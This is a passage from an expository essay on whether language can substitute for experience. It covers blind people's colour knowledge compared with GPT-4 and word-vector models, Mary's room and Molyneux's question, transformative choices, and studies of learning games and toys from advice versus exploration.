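| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (could be chance) |

The two columns cannot be compared because the first averages individual participants' correlations and the second mostly compares group averages. The gap between 0.86 and 0.51 within the second column is informative, however. Blind participants knew that a fairy tale book has more colours than a manual, but they agreed less with sighted people about which pairs differ most. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people partly rely on visual memory, and the participants' explanations fit this. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that they are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

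GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by about as much as people did. This confirms that text contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are. But some of its answers, such as the number of colours it gave for scrapbooking tape, were unlike anyone's. It also based its answer about manuals on "most I've seen", although it had never seen any. Its closer agreement with blind people on the pairs might mean that both learned from language, but with only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 may be partly luck. The model dates from 2023, so these results indicate that a machine can learn at least this much about colourfulness from text.

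### Word patterns or theories?

A blind person who says that fairy tale books are colourful may have worked it out from what such books are for. She may also have picked up, without thinking about it, that people use words like "colourful" and "bright" when they talk about children's books. Researchers disagree about which explains more of what blind people know about colour.

On one account, people learn from *co-occurrence*, meaning which words appear together or in similar contexts. On the other, they use an *intuitive theory*, an everyday causal understanding of a subject, to infer things they have never observed or heard about. For example, someone who thinks manufacturers use colour to attract children can work out what a toy she has never heard of probably looks like.

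The debate began with the 2019 study of animals by Kim and colleagues. They gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They also measured how easy each property is to describe, by calculating how often two sighted people's descriptions would use the same word. If blind people mainly remember what sighted people tell them, they should do best on the property that is easiest to describe.

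| Animals sorted by | Chance that two sighted people's words match | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The result was the opposite. Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though it was the easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. If they know that something is a bird, they can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is.

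The blind participants' mistakes support this. Most mammals have fur, and 30 per cent of blind participants said that elephants do and half said that hippos do, but they were no more likely than sighted people to say that a bird has fur. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, and most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Fish generally have scales, and 55 per cent of blind participants said that sharks do, compared with 20 per cent of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

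Locke could explain the table differently. Blind people have touched many shapes and textures, so when they hear that something is round they can connect the word to a memory, whereas "white" connects only to other words. Kim and colleagues grant that their results can't fully rule this out. But Locke's account does not explain why blind people know that two strawberries are more likely to match in colour than two books.

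Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, objected that people may rarely mention a colour even if it is easy to describe, such as the grey of an elephant. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often in 750 million words of film and television subtitles was not the animal's typical colour. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". Blind people might therefore rely on descriptions after all, and get colours wrong because the descriptions are misleading.

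This weakens the argument from the table, but it also counts against the simplest version of learning from co-occurrence. Someone who only counted words would conclude that elephants are white and panthers are pink. Kim, Elli and Bedny point out in *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019) that blind people gave typical colours more often than untypical ones. They think listeners interpret what they hear. A person who says "this crow is white" presumably mentions the colour because crows usually aren't white, and listeners don't treat the name "Red Lion Hotel" as evidence about the colour of lions.

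Co-occurrence can also work less directly. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan used programs that learn by predicting which words surround a given word. These programs represent each word as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The distances between the vectors for animal names partly matched how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals. The vectors also largely separated birds, fish and mammals. These categories matter because a blind person who infers that an ostrich has feathers first has to learn that it is a bird.

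In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that blind people may well learn the categories through language. But on every measure, blind and sighted people were more like each other than like the program. The program also made errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. That error shows a failure to understand what a fish is, whereas thinking that hippos have fur is applying a sensible rule to an exception.

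Later work shows that indirect co-occurrence can help predict how blind people rate colours. van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, reanalysed a New Zealand study in which 12 blind and 20 sighted people rated nine colours on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. To score blue on the cold-to-hot scale, they took the vectors a program had learned for "cold" and "hot" and subtracted the first from the second to get a direction from cold to hot. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between this direction and the vector for "blue", where a higher cosine means blue is closer to the hot end. These scores predicted both groups' ratings, though less strongly for blind people. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.46 standard deviations in blind people's ratings and 0.68 in sighted people's.

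Programs trained on fiction predicted the ratings best, and those trained on transcripts of speech did worst. Van Paridon and colleagues suspect this is because novels more often describe people turning blue with cold or green with envy. But sighted students who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the programs'.

When the researchers removed every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives, about one per cent of the text, the program did as well as before. They then asked students for words that link a colour with an adjective, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe, and removed every sentence containing one of the 242 most common suggestions. That was 31 per cent of the text, and the program did much worse. The loss of text alone does not explain this, because removing 80 per cent of the text by a different rule hurt its performance less. In *Implicit Communication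 of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan conclude that such programs learn mainly through a third word. For example, people say that bananas are yellow and, separately, that bananas are ripe, and the program connects yellow with ripe.

All this shows that a learner could pick up such associations from language alone, but not that blind people do. The best evidence that they also use causal beliefs comes from their explanations, their mistakes and their answers about the imaginary island. But it is stronger evidence against the simple programs of 2019 than against statistical learning in general, because GPT-4 also learned by predicting words and handled fairy tale books about as well as people did. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has something like a causal theory or has just stored far more text than any person could remember. Part of their argument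 that people use theories is that someone with a limited memory does better to learn what colours are for than to memorise the colours of thousands of objects.

The two accounts are also less opposed than the exchange of letters suggests. Ostarek and colleagues called the appeal to kinds circular, because people have to learn the kinds from language as well. But people can infer a lot from a little of this learning. Somebody who hears once that birds have feathers can apply it to every bird she hears about afterwards. Co-occurrence may supply many of the beliefs from which people then reason. To find out how many, researchers would have to control what people hear. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) proposes such experiments, which would vary how often a colour and a concept occur together and test what people learn.

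### Where blind people's knowledge differs

Inference from kinds works less well for details. In the animal study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows. Blind people can in principle learn size by touch, but few people, blind or sighted, have handled a bear.

Blind people may also know an object's colour without using it to group objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. A blind shopper can't use colour to find the lemons quickly, as a sighted shopper can, so she has little reason to organise fruit by it.

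Associations between colour and the other senses are weaker in blind people too. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age tend to say that red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. Blind people also differed more from one another in the New Zealand ratings, so the group average hides the fact that some answer much as sighted people do and others don't.

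Colour-blind people provide a milder test, since they see some colours but confuse others. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021) compared 64 red-green colour-blind men with 66 other men. The two groups linked colours to very similar emotions, with a correlation of 0.82 when they read colour names and 0.80 when they saw patches. Adults therefore don't seem to need normal colour vision to make these associations, but the colour-blind men may have learned some of them from colours they could see.

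*Statistical or Embodied?* (2025) compares people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and language models on colour metaphors. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when the researchers asked for the opposite colour to "math", people most often chose pink and the language model most often chose purple. According to Guilbeault, one of the researchers, such differences arise because people's reasoning is based on perception. Studying people born blind would be a better test of that explanation, because they share other people's language and culture but have never seen pink.

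*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025) summarises brain studies suggesting that blind and sighted people both have a form of colour knowledge derived from language, and that sighted people have an additional form derived from the senses. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) explains that the brains of blind people respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to "freedom", which nobody can perceive, so blind people do not simply treat visual things as abstract ideas. Their brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which they have felt on their skin.

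## Is there anything that only experience can teach?

Many blind adults know what colours are for, but this is different from knowing what it is like to see one. Philosophers usually discuss the difference by imagining a scientist who knows more about colour than anyone alive but has never seen any.

### Mary's room

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a specialist in how the brain handles vision. She lives in a black-and-white room and studies the outside world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information there is about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky, including what causes each brain state and what that state causes in turn. She can therefore trace how light from the sky leads someone to say "The sky is blue". One day somebody lets her out and she sees a ripe tomato. Jackson asks whether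 she learns anything.

Jackson thought it obvious that she does, and argued as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. After her release, she learns something about colour vision that she did not know.
3. Therefore, some information about colour vision is not physical.

If Mary learns something when she first sees colour, physicalism (the view that all correct information is physical information) is false. Whatever one thinks of physicalism, Mary is also a good test of what stories can teach, because she has been given the most complete scientific account of colour vision possible and has understood it. If she still has something to learn, more lectures could not have taught it to her.

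Jackson also described a man called Fred, who puts ordinary readers in Mary's position. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees red. He sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps. If someone blindfolds him and mixes them up, he makes the same two heaps again once the blindfold is off. Scientists could learn exactly how his eyes separate the wavelengths and still wonder what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then learned to give everybody eyes like Fred's, people would expect to find out what it looks like.

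Some philosophers deny that Mary learns anything. Daniel Dennett imagined someone trying to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. He thought she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect a nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains that defenders of Jackson can grant this. If Mary works out that she is seeing blue, she can connect everything she knew about blue with how it looks, but she still had to find out how it looks. The psychologist Knut Nordby studied colour vision and saw no colours himself, but unlike Mary he did not know all the physical facts, so his case cannot settle the matter.

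When Mary sees the sky, she learns both what it is like to see blue and that this is the colour other people see when they look at a clear sky. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separated the two with a character called Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to a house with abstract paintings and brightly painted chairs, but no bananas and no view of the sky. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide. She now knows what it is like to see each colour, but not which one is the colour of the sky, and she might guess red. She finds out when she goes outside, though a friend could have told her by pointing at the blue slide and saying "that one". So a few words can tell someone which colour the sky is if she has already seen the colour, but whether words could have replaced seeing it is a harder question.

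### What does Mary gain?

Jackson originally answered that Mary learns a new fact, about a quality of experience that physical science leaves out. The main difficulty is explaining what such a quality does. If every physical event has a physical cause, then Mary's nerves and muscles fully explain how her lips move when she says "So that's red!" The redness of her experience appears to play no part in what she says about it, so it is hard to see how she could know about it. In 1982 Jackson accepted that these qualities might have no physical effects. He compared their apparent effects to a scene in a Western where Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back John Wayne's head, although the projector produces both images. He later changed his mind, writing in *Postscript on Qualia* that the redness of red can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical world, and that his argument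 fails.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow defend the ability view, which holds that Mary gains abilities but no facts. Both say she gains the ability to imagine seeing red, and Lewis adds the abilities to remember and recognise it. Lewis compared Mary to a simple machine that recognises patterns by matching them against stored templates. The machine may have a full description of a pattern it has never been shown but no way to turn the description into a template, so it has the information in a form it cannot use. When someone shows it the pattern, it makes a template and gains the ability to recognise that pattern.

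Earl Conee objected with the case of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she knows. She is now able to imagine cherry red, but Conee argued that until she does, she does not know what it is like to see it, so having the ability is not the same as knowing. Someone can surely also have the knowledge without the ability, as when a person with no visual imagination stares at a green wall and knows what green is like while she looks at it. Cath notes in *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”* (2024) that the ability view has few defenders today, but still thinks that Lewis's abilities explain how people keep such knowledge once the experience is over.

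Conee himself held that Mary becomes acquainted with a property. She may have already known every truth about the redness of experiences, including which objects produce it, but now she knows it in the most direct way possible, by having an experience with that property. This is a little like the difference between reading about Norwich and going there. Brie Gertler replied that a physicalist who takes this view must explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know this property, when scientists can study other physical properties from outside. People who think the property is not physical can explain this more readily.

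Most physicalists prefer to say that Mary comes to know an old fact under a new concept. Suppose John knows that John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. When his memory comes back, he learns something important, yet there is no new fact about where anybody is. Similarly, Mary already knew about a certain process in people's brains, and she can now think about it in a way that only someone who has undergone it can.

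When people know one thing in two ways, they usually identify it by two different properties. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, because she identifies Venus in one case as what appears in the morning and in the other as what appears in the evening. If Mary identifies the brain process first by its physical properties and then by how it feels, the feel seems to be a further property, which is again a problem for physicalism. Brian Loar replied that Mary's new concept refers to the experience directly, without relying on any further property. His critics doubt that this explains how closely people know their own experiences.

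These answers have different consequences for what a told account could have done for Mary.

| What Mary gains | Could a told account have given it to her? |
|---|---|
| A new fact | An account in physical terms could not. Someone who had seen red might try to state the fact, but Mary would not fully understand her. |
| Abilities | Perhaps in principle, but words alone seldom produce an ability, as the swimming pupil found. |
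| Acquaintance with a property | No, because acquaintance here means having the experience. |
| A new concept for a known fact | It could give her the fact, but not the new way of thinking about it. |

Jackson's original view is the only one on which Mary lacked a fact while she was in the room. On the other three, the lectures left out no fact, even though they could not have taught her what red is like. This is a more modest claim than "some things only experience can teach" suggests, and it seems more plausible because it does not require a quality that makes no difference to anything Mary says or does.

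Derek Ball and Michael Tye question even the claim about concepts. People often have concepts they understand poorly, because they rely on others who understand them better. By that standard, Mary had the concept of red all along, since she learned the word from people who use it properly. Torin Alter replied that she had the concept but had not mastered it, because mastery takes experience. This seems right, but it makes the question one of degree.

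On Lewis's view, experience isn't strictly necessary either. A future surgeon could put Mary's brain into the state of someone who had seen red, and she would then be able to imagine the colour. A single experience also doesn't teach everything. Cath describes Ms Scarlet, a character invented by the philosopher Andrew Lee. She lives in a black-and-white room but may spend five minutes a day looking at a hundred labelled chips in different shades of red. Without the labels, she does very badly at saying which chip is scarlet on the first day, but she gets better over the following weeks. Experience can also fail to leave lasting knowledge. The philosopher Barbara Montero remembers that labour pains hurt, but says she can't remember what they felt like.

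### The missing shade of blue

Mary has no experience of colour, but most listeners have some experience that resembles what they hear about. Hume held that people's simplest ideas are all copies of things they have perceived, but he thought of an exception. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out all the others from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume believed the man could imagine the missing shade, but thought the case so unusual that he kept his general rule.

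Conee's Martha is in much the same position, and her case supports learning from stories more than Conee's argument required. The single sentence "it is midway between burgundy red and fire red" gave her the ability to imagine a colour she had never seen, and she only had to use it. Mary could presumably do the same with a missing shade of grey, but she could not work out from any number of greys how red differs from them. The blues in Hume's example form a series, so the man knows how the missing shade differs from its neighbours, and by how much.

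Jackson did not think any of this helped physicalists. If they were right, he argued, Mary would already have the information and would not need to extrapolate. But extrapolation matters a great deal to the question about stories, because listeners normally have to do it.

The philosopher Amy Kind calls the method *imaginative scaffolding*. A person imagines a new experience by adding, removing or changing parts of experiences she has had. Cath's example is an ambulance officer who reads about war. She has treated people in shock and seen terrible injuries, and she remembers how she felt. She can learn from a veteran's book which of these memories to use and how to alter them. She will probably imagine combat more accurately than an office worker who reads the same book.

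The method needs parts to work with. Kind asks whether some experiences are "undifferentiated wholes", which Werner, another philosopher, calls "atomic experiences". If seeing red is one of these, it shares no parts with anything Mary knows, so she has nothing to build it from. It is unclear whether any experience is atomic, since a taste that seems simple at first may turn out to have several components. But the idea would explain why people find it plausible that a book can teach them something about war, but not that one could teach them what seeing red is like.

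Having had the component experiences may not be enough to imagine a new one. Cath points out that someone who has never tried goody gumdrops, a New Zealand ice cream, can imagine *that* it tastes partly like ice cream and partly like bubble gum, but this is not the same as imagining the taste. A defender of scaffolding could answer that a person who knows both flavours well and makes the effort to combine them might come quite close.

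But someone who imagines an experience may not know whether she has imagined it correctly. Cath also describes Eric, an American whose Australian friends enjoy telling him lies about Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. Eric vividly imagines it as sweet and rather like liquorice, and he can't tell from imagining it that he is wrong. A listener who relies on a bad description may not find out until she tastes the thing herself. Martha does better because her instructions, "midway between burgundy and fire red", are exact. "A bit like liquorice" would leave much more room for error even if it were true.

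### From touch to sight

People can also have plenty of direct experience of a thing, but only through one sense. In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux wrote to Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch. He asked whether the man, if he suddenly gained his sight, could tell which was which just by looking. Locke said no. According to *Many Molyneux Questions*, he thought that touch and sight give people different ideas of a cube, and that the man would not yet have formed the visual one.

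For a long time this was mainly a thought experiment, because doctors in rich countries treat curable blindness in infancy. In India, many children with curable blindness go untreated for years. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports on an experiment that Richard Held and colleagues published in 2011, with patients from Project Prakash, which finds and treats such children. The five patients were aged 8 to 17. Four were born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery, all five could tell light from dark and two could tell where a bright light came from, but none could make out shapes.

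The researchers gave the patients a matching task within two days of the operation on their first eye. The task used 20 pairs of simple solid shapes from a children's set, which were large so that poor eyesight would matter less. A patient felt or looked at one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| How patients met the shape | How they chose between the pair | Correct |
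|---|---|---|
| By touch | By touch | 98% |
| By sight | By sight | 92% |
| By touch | By sight | 58% |

The patients could tell the shapes apart by touch and by sight, but were barely better than chance at matching what they felt to what they saw. The researchers later retested three of them with new shapes, two within a week and the third after nearly five months. These three patients chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody had trained them in between, so they had learned to match the shapes through ordinary looking and handling. Alvaro Pascual-Leone, a Harvard neuroscientist, told reporters that this was too fast for the brain to have rewired itself much, and that the patients were "not starting from zero".

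The result seems to support Locke, but with five patients and 20 pairs of shapes, the experiment could easily have missed a slight ability to match shapes by touch and sight on the first day. A more serious criticism is that the patients may not yet have seen the shapes as solid objects. Someone can match two identical pictures of a cube by their outlines or patches of light and dark, without seeing a cube. The 92 per cent score therefore doesn't establish that the patients saw solid shapes, as Molyneux's question requires. The philosopher John Schwenkler suggested letting patients move around the objects to help them see depth, or using flat shapes, so that they wouldn't need to.

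Held and colleagues accepted that patients who could see in depth from the start might have done better. They doubted that gaining this ability explained the later improvement, because other newly sighted patients took months, not days, to learn to make sense of a visual scene. They thought it more likely that the patients had learned how flat features such as corners and edges look and feel. If so, the patients did have to learn the link between sight and touch, as Locke supposed, but they learned it very quickly.

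The result also leaves part of the philosophical question open. *Newly sighted perceivers and the relation between sight and touch* (2024) explains that philosophers have used Molyneux's question to discuss whether a person could reasonably doubt that the shape she sees is the same one she feels. A patient whose vision is still blurry may fail to match a cube she sees to one she has felt for reasons unrelated to that doubt.

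Words would probably have helped these patients little on the first day. They could have understood a description of a cube, with its flat faces and eight corners, much better than Mary understood "red", but in terms of touch. To pick out the cube by sight, they would have needed to know what a corner looks like. A week later, the same description might have been enough.

### Choosing what one has never tried

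Some decisions seem to depend on what an experience will be like. The American philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it also changes what kind of person she is, for instance by replacing her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which for most people is both.

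In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul starts from the usual advice that couples should think carefully about what having a child would be like for them. Decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, makes this advice precise. A person gives each possible outcome of each option a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and chooses the option with the highest total. But Paul argues that a woman without children is in Mary's position. She can't know from her own experience what it will be like to have her own child, so she doesn't know what feelings and desires it will cause in her and can't give the outcome a value. If she decides based on what she thinks it would be like, her choice is not rational, whether she decides to have a child or not.

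The natural reply is that she could ask some parents. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa accept that parents could not tell her what being a parent is like, but deny that she needs to know this to estimate how good or bad it would be. Most people have never been tortured, yet they easily decide to avoid it. Suppose a funfair has a free "Mystery Closet" that offers a very rare experience, and all of its thousands of visitors say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has an excellent reason to go in.

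Reports help even when people disagree. If half of those who try durian like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each outcome a probability of 0.5. Suppose she values a pleasant taste at 4 and slight nausea at −2. The expected value of trying durian is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, so she should try it. She can also watch what people do, such as whether they come back for more, and compare the new experience with similar ones she has had. Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that people can form reasonable expectations about parenthood, and that these are enough for a rational choice.

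Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much, because almost every decision carries some chance of a new experience. Accepting a first date, for example, carries a small chance of leading to parenthood, so if nobody can put a value on parenthood, decision theory cannot tell anyone whether to go.

The reply succeeds against the claim that only experience can tell people how much they would value something. Parents' reports are a less reliable guide than those of the visitors to the closet, because parents differ more from one another and may be reluctant to admit regret. This makes the estimate less certain, but decision theory can handle uncertainty.

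Reports help less with the other half of Paul's case. A transformative experience also changes how people value things, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. A woman who loves solitude and long journeys may have friends who once loved them too, but who now have children and truthfully tell her that they are happy and don't miss their old lives. She then has good evidence that she would be satisfied as a parent, but she may still wonder whether she wants to become someone who no longer cares about travelling. Dougherty and colleagues regard such difficulties as familiar problems for decision theory that are not specific to unknown experiences, and they seem to be right in this case. Having the child would not settle the matter for her either, because she would then be judging by her new preferences.

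## How do advice and first-hand trial work together?

Most learners can combine a story with some experience of their own, though a woman deciding whether to have a child can't try it first. The mushroom picker who has heard about the forager's cousin still walks through the wood, and what she finds there may support the story or count against it. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) proposed a single rule for combining the two and compared it with how people learn to play video games.

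### One rule for words and observations

In these games the player moves a dark blue square around a screen full of other coloured squares. Touching a yellow one may kill the player, win the level or do nothing, and nobody explains which. The player can find out by touching it, or by reading a note from someone who has played before. The rule for using both kinds of evidence is:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

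T is a theory of how the game works, covering what each colour does, what happens when two colours touch, and how the player wins or loses. E is everything the player has seen so far, and L is the advice. P(T) is the player's prior for the theory, and P(E | T) is the likelihood of what she has seen. P(L | T) is the likelihood of the advice, which here is the probability that a speaker who believed the theory would write this note. P(T | E, L) is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the player multiplies the three numbers for each theory, then scales the results to add up to 1.

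Suppose a player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that yellow squares kill. She reads "avoid yellow", which a previous player would write with probability 0.6 if yellow kills and 0.05 if it is harmless, perhaps by mistake. She then loses a life while touching a yellow square and a pink one at once. The probability of this is 0.9 if yellow kills and 0.3 if it doesn't, since pink might be the killer. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108 for "yellow kills" and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.012 for "yellow is harmless". The odds that yellow kills are now nine to one, or 90 per cent. The advice alone would have raised her estimate to 75 per cent, and the accident alone to 43 per cent.

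Multiplying the likelihoods is right only if the advice and the experience are separate pieces of evidence. They are separate here because the adviser finished playing before this player began.

Colas and colleagues built a program that learns by this rule. Each candidate theory is a small piece of code that can run as a game. To estimate P(E | T), the program returns to an earlier moment, repeats its move 20 times under the theory, and counts how often the observed event happens again.

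Estimating P(L | T) is harder, because nobody has a formula for what people write. The researchers used LLaMA-3.1-70B, a language model released by Meta in 2024 that assigns a probability to every possible next word. They gave it a description of one theory, with instructions to write advice for a future player. They then read off the probability it assigned to each successive word of the note the previous player had actually written, and multiplied these to get the probability of the whole note. They did the same for other theories. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable after a description in which yellow kills the player than after one in which it doesn't.

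The probability of any exact note is tiny, and Colas and colleagues admit that the language model does not accurately capture how people write, but they argue that only the comparison between theories matters. This is fair if the model's errors are about the same size for every theory, which they may not be when people write in ways the model predicts poorly.

There are also too many theories to check, more than 10²⁰ for a game with only five kinds of object. The program keeps 20 at a time and tries changing one rule in each. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the note, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and the program tries the rules suggested by the answers more often. When the researchers switched this off, the program lost about two thirds of its gain from advice. So the notes helped mainly by suggesting theories the program would otherwise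 have taken a long time to reach, and less by helping it choose between theories it already had.

### Ten games, with and without a note

Each of the 120 participants played five of the ten games, which had four levels each. Players had 15 lives per game, but Colas and colleagues report performance within the first ten lives. Forty people learned only by playing. Another 40 also received a note from one of those players, and the last 40 received a note that the program had written after playing. The people who wrote notes earned the same bonus as their reader, so they had good reason to be helpful. Readers knew that the notes might contain mistakes.

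When people had another person's note, the median number of attempts they needed fell from 4 to 2.25. With the same notes, the program's median fell from 2.5 to 1.25. In four of the games, players whose note warned them of a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often. In the game *relational*, players make new objects by pushing others together, and those who had read about this found the essential combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster.

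Colas and colleagues also scored each player from 0 to 1, with higher scores for solving more levels and solving them sooner. The table shows how much a note added to the score.

| Who was learning | Gain from a person's note | Gain from the program's note |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| The program | 0.04 | 0.09 |

People did about equally well with either kind of note, and the difference between 0.12 and 0.15 could be chance. The program learned clearly more from notes written by the program. This held even when one copy wrote notes based on what human players had seen and other copies read them, so the advantage didn't come from knowing more than the human writers. People wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which anyone who has seen the film will take to mean that orange will keep coming after them. The program's way of estimating P(L | T) assumes a writer who lists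 rules in plain sentences, and it learned less from writers who didn't. So the claim that only the comparison between theories matters is too optimistic.

Advice helped people least in games of fast reaction, such as *aliens*, where the player shoots moving squares and dodges their fire. A note can't train anyone's fingers. (*Portals*, a game with teleporters, appears in the paper both among the games that advice helped most and among those it helped least.)

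When Colas and colleagues gave one version of the program the true rules, it solved most games in its first life. A complete and accurate note, fully understood, would therefore leave that version almost nothing to learn by trial. In *avoidGeorge*, a game about protecting allies from a pursuer, the median person playing without advice solved none of the four levels, while the program solved all four. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the program's accurate short-term planning, so a person who knew every rule of the game might still lose.

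The researchers also had LLaMA-3.1-70B play without the rest of the program. It solved no levels in seven of the ten games, and advice didn't significantly help it. The model is old by late-2026 standards, so this result is poor evidence of how well current language models can use advice.

### When advice stops people from looking

About 11 per cent of the human notes contained an error. One note for *avoidGeorge* warned that green squares were dangerous, when they were harmless. Neither the person who read it nor the program touched a green square in the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average. This is a single note with two readers, but it shows a problem with the rule, which treats advice and experience as separate factors even though advice also affects which experiences a player has. People who believe a false warning avoid the evidence that would refute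 it, whereas those who believe a false promise ("touch the green ones, they help you") find out it is wrong the first time they try it.

The program is especially vulnerable to the writer's mistakes because it assumes the writer's theory is true. It has no separate estimate of how likely the writer is to be wrong, which the 0.05 in the example above partly represented. Reid thought people start out with much the same trust. Colas and colleagues think a better program would need some way to estimate how reliable its advisers are.

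Even accurate teaching can stop people from exploring. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, a button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and one pipe had a mirror inside. An adult told the first group of children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. With the second group, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. The third group saw her find the toy, apparently for the first time, and make it squeak by accident. The fourth group saw no function. The children then played with the toy by themselves.

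| What the adult did | Playing time | Different kinds of action | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak by accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The adult encouraged all four groups to work out how the toy worked, but children in the first group tried fewer things and found fewer functions. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that trying fewer things was reasonable. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show every function so that the child forms the right belief about it. If she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find.

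Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks and that it also lights up. If it only squeaks, a good teacher is certain to show the squeak alone. If it also lights up, she might show only the squeak one time in ten. After a lesson in which she shows only the squeak, the odds are ten to one that the toy does nothing else. But an adult who doesn't know the toy is equally likely to set off the squeak by accident in either case, so the child learns nothing about the light from the accident and still has good reason to look for it.

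In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. This fits the argument because a lesson for another child covers what a child needs to know, while a lesson for an adult might skip things adults already know.

The same reasoning applies to written advice. P(L | T) is the probability of the whole note, including what the writer left out. If a note lists three deadly colours and doesn't mention green, a reader has some reason to think green is safe. This inference saves a lot of time when the writer knew the whole game, but it is risky when they didn't.

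The order of teaching and trying seems to matter too. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated the experiment in Hungary with 148 preschoolers and a new toy. Some children first played with the toy until they found one function themselves, and then the adult said, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" These children then tried 5.8 kinds of action on average, compared with 4.4 for children who heard much the same words after a demonstration. Both groups spent about half their time on the function the adult had picked out, so the instruction still guided children's play when it came after their own discovery.

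The result is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because when Zsoldos and Király pooled the groups, children who had received either kind of instruction tried somewhat fewer things than children who had received none. The researchers also had to replace ten children who would not or could not find a function on their own, and these may be the children who most need a demonstration. A teacher can also tell children that there is more to find. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, direct verbal teaching may by default produce the most faithful copying and the least experimentation, but teachers can change this by making their intentions clear. Children copy pointless steps more faithfully when told "this is how we do it" than when told "this is how she always does it".

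### Passing it on

A note can come from someone who hasn't mastered the game. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight to play ten games of the same kind. Each person had only two lives per game and then passed a note to the next player, who could keep it, add to it or rewrite it after playing.

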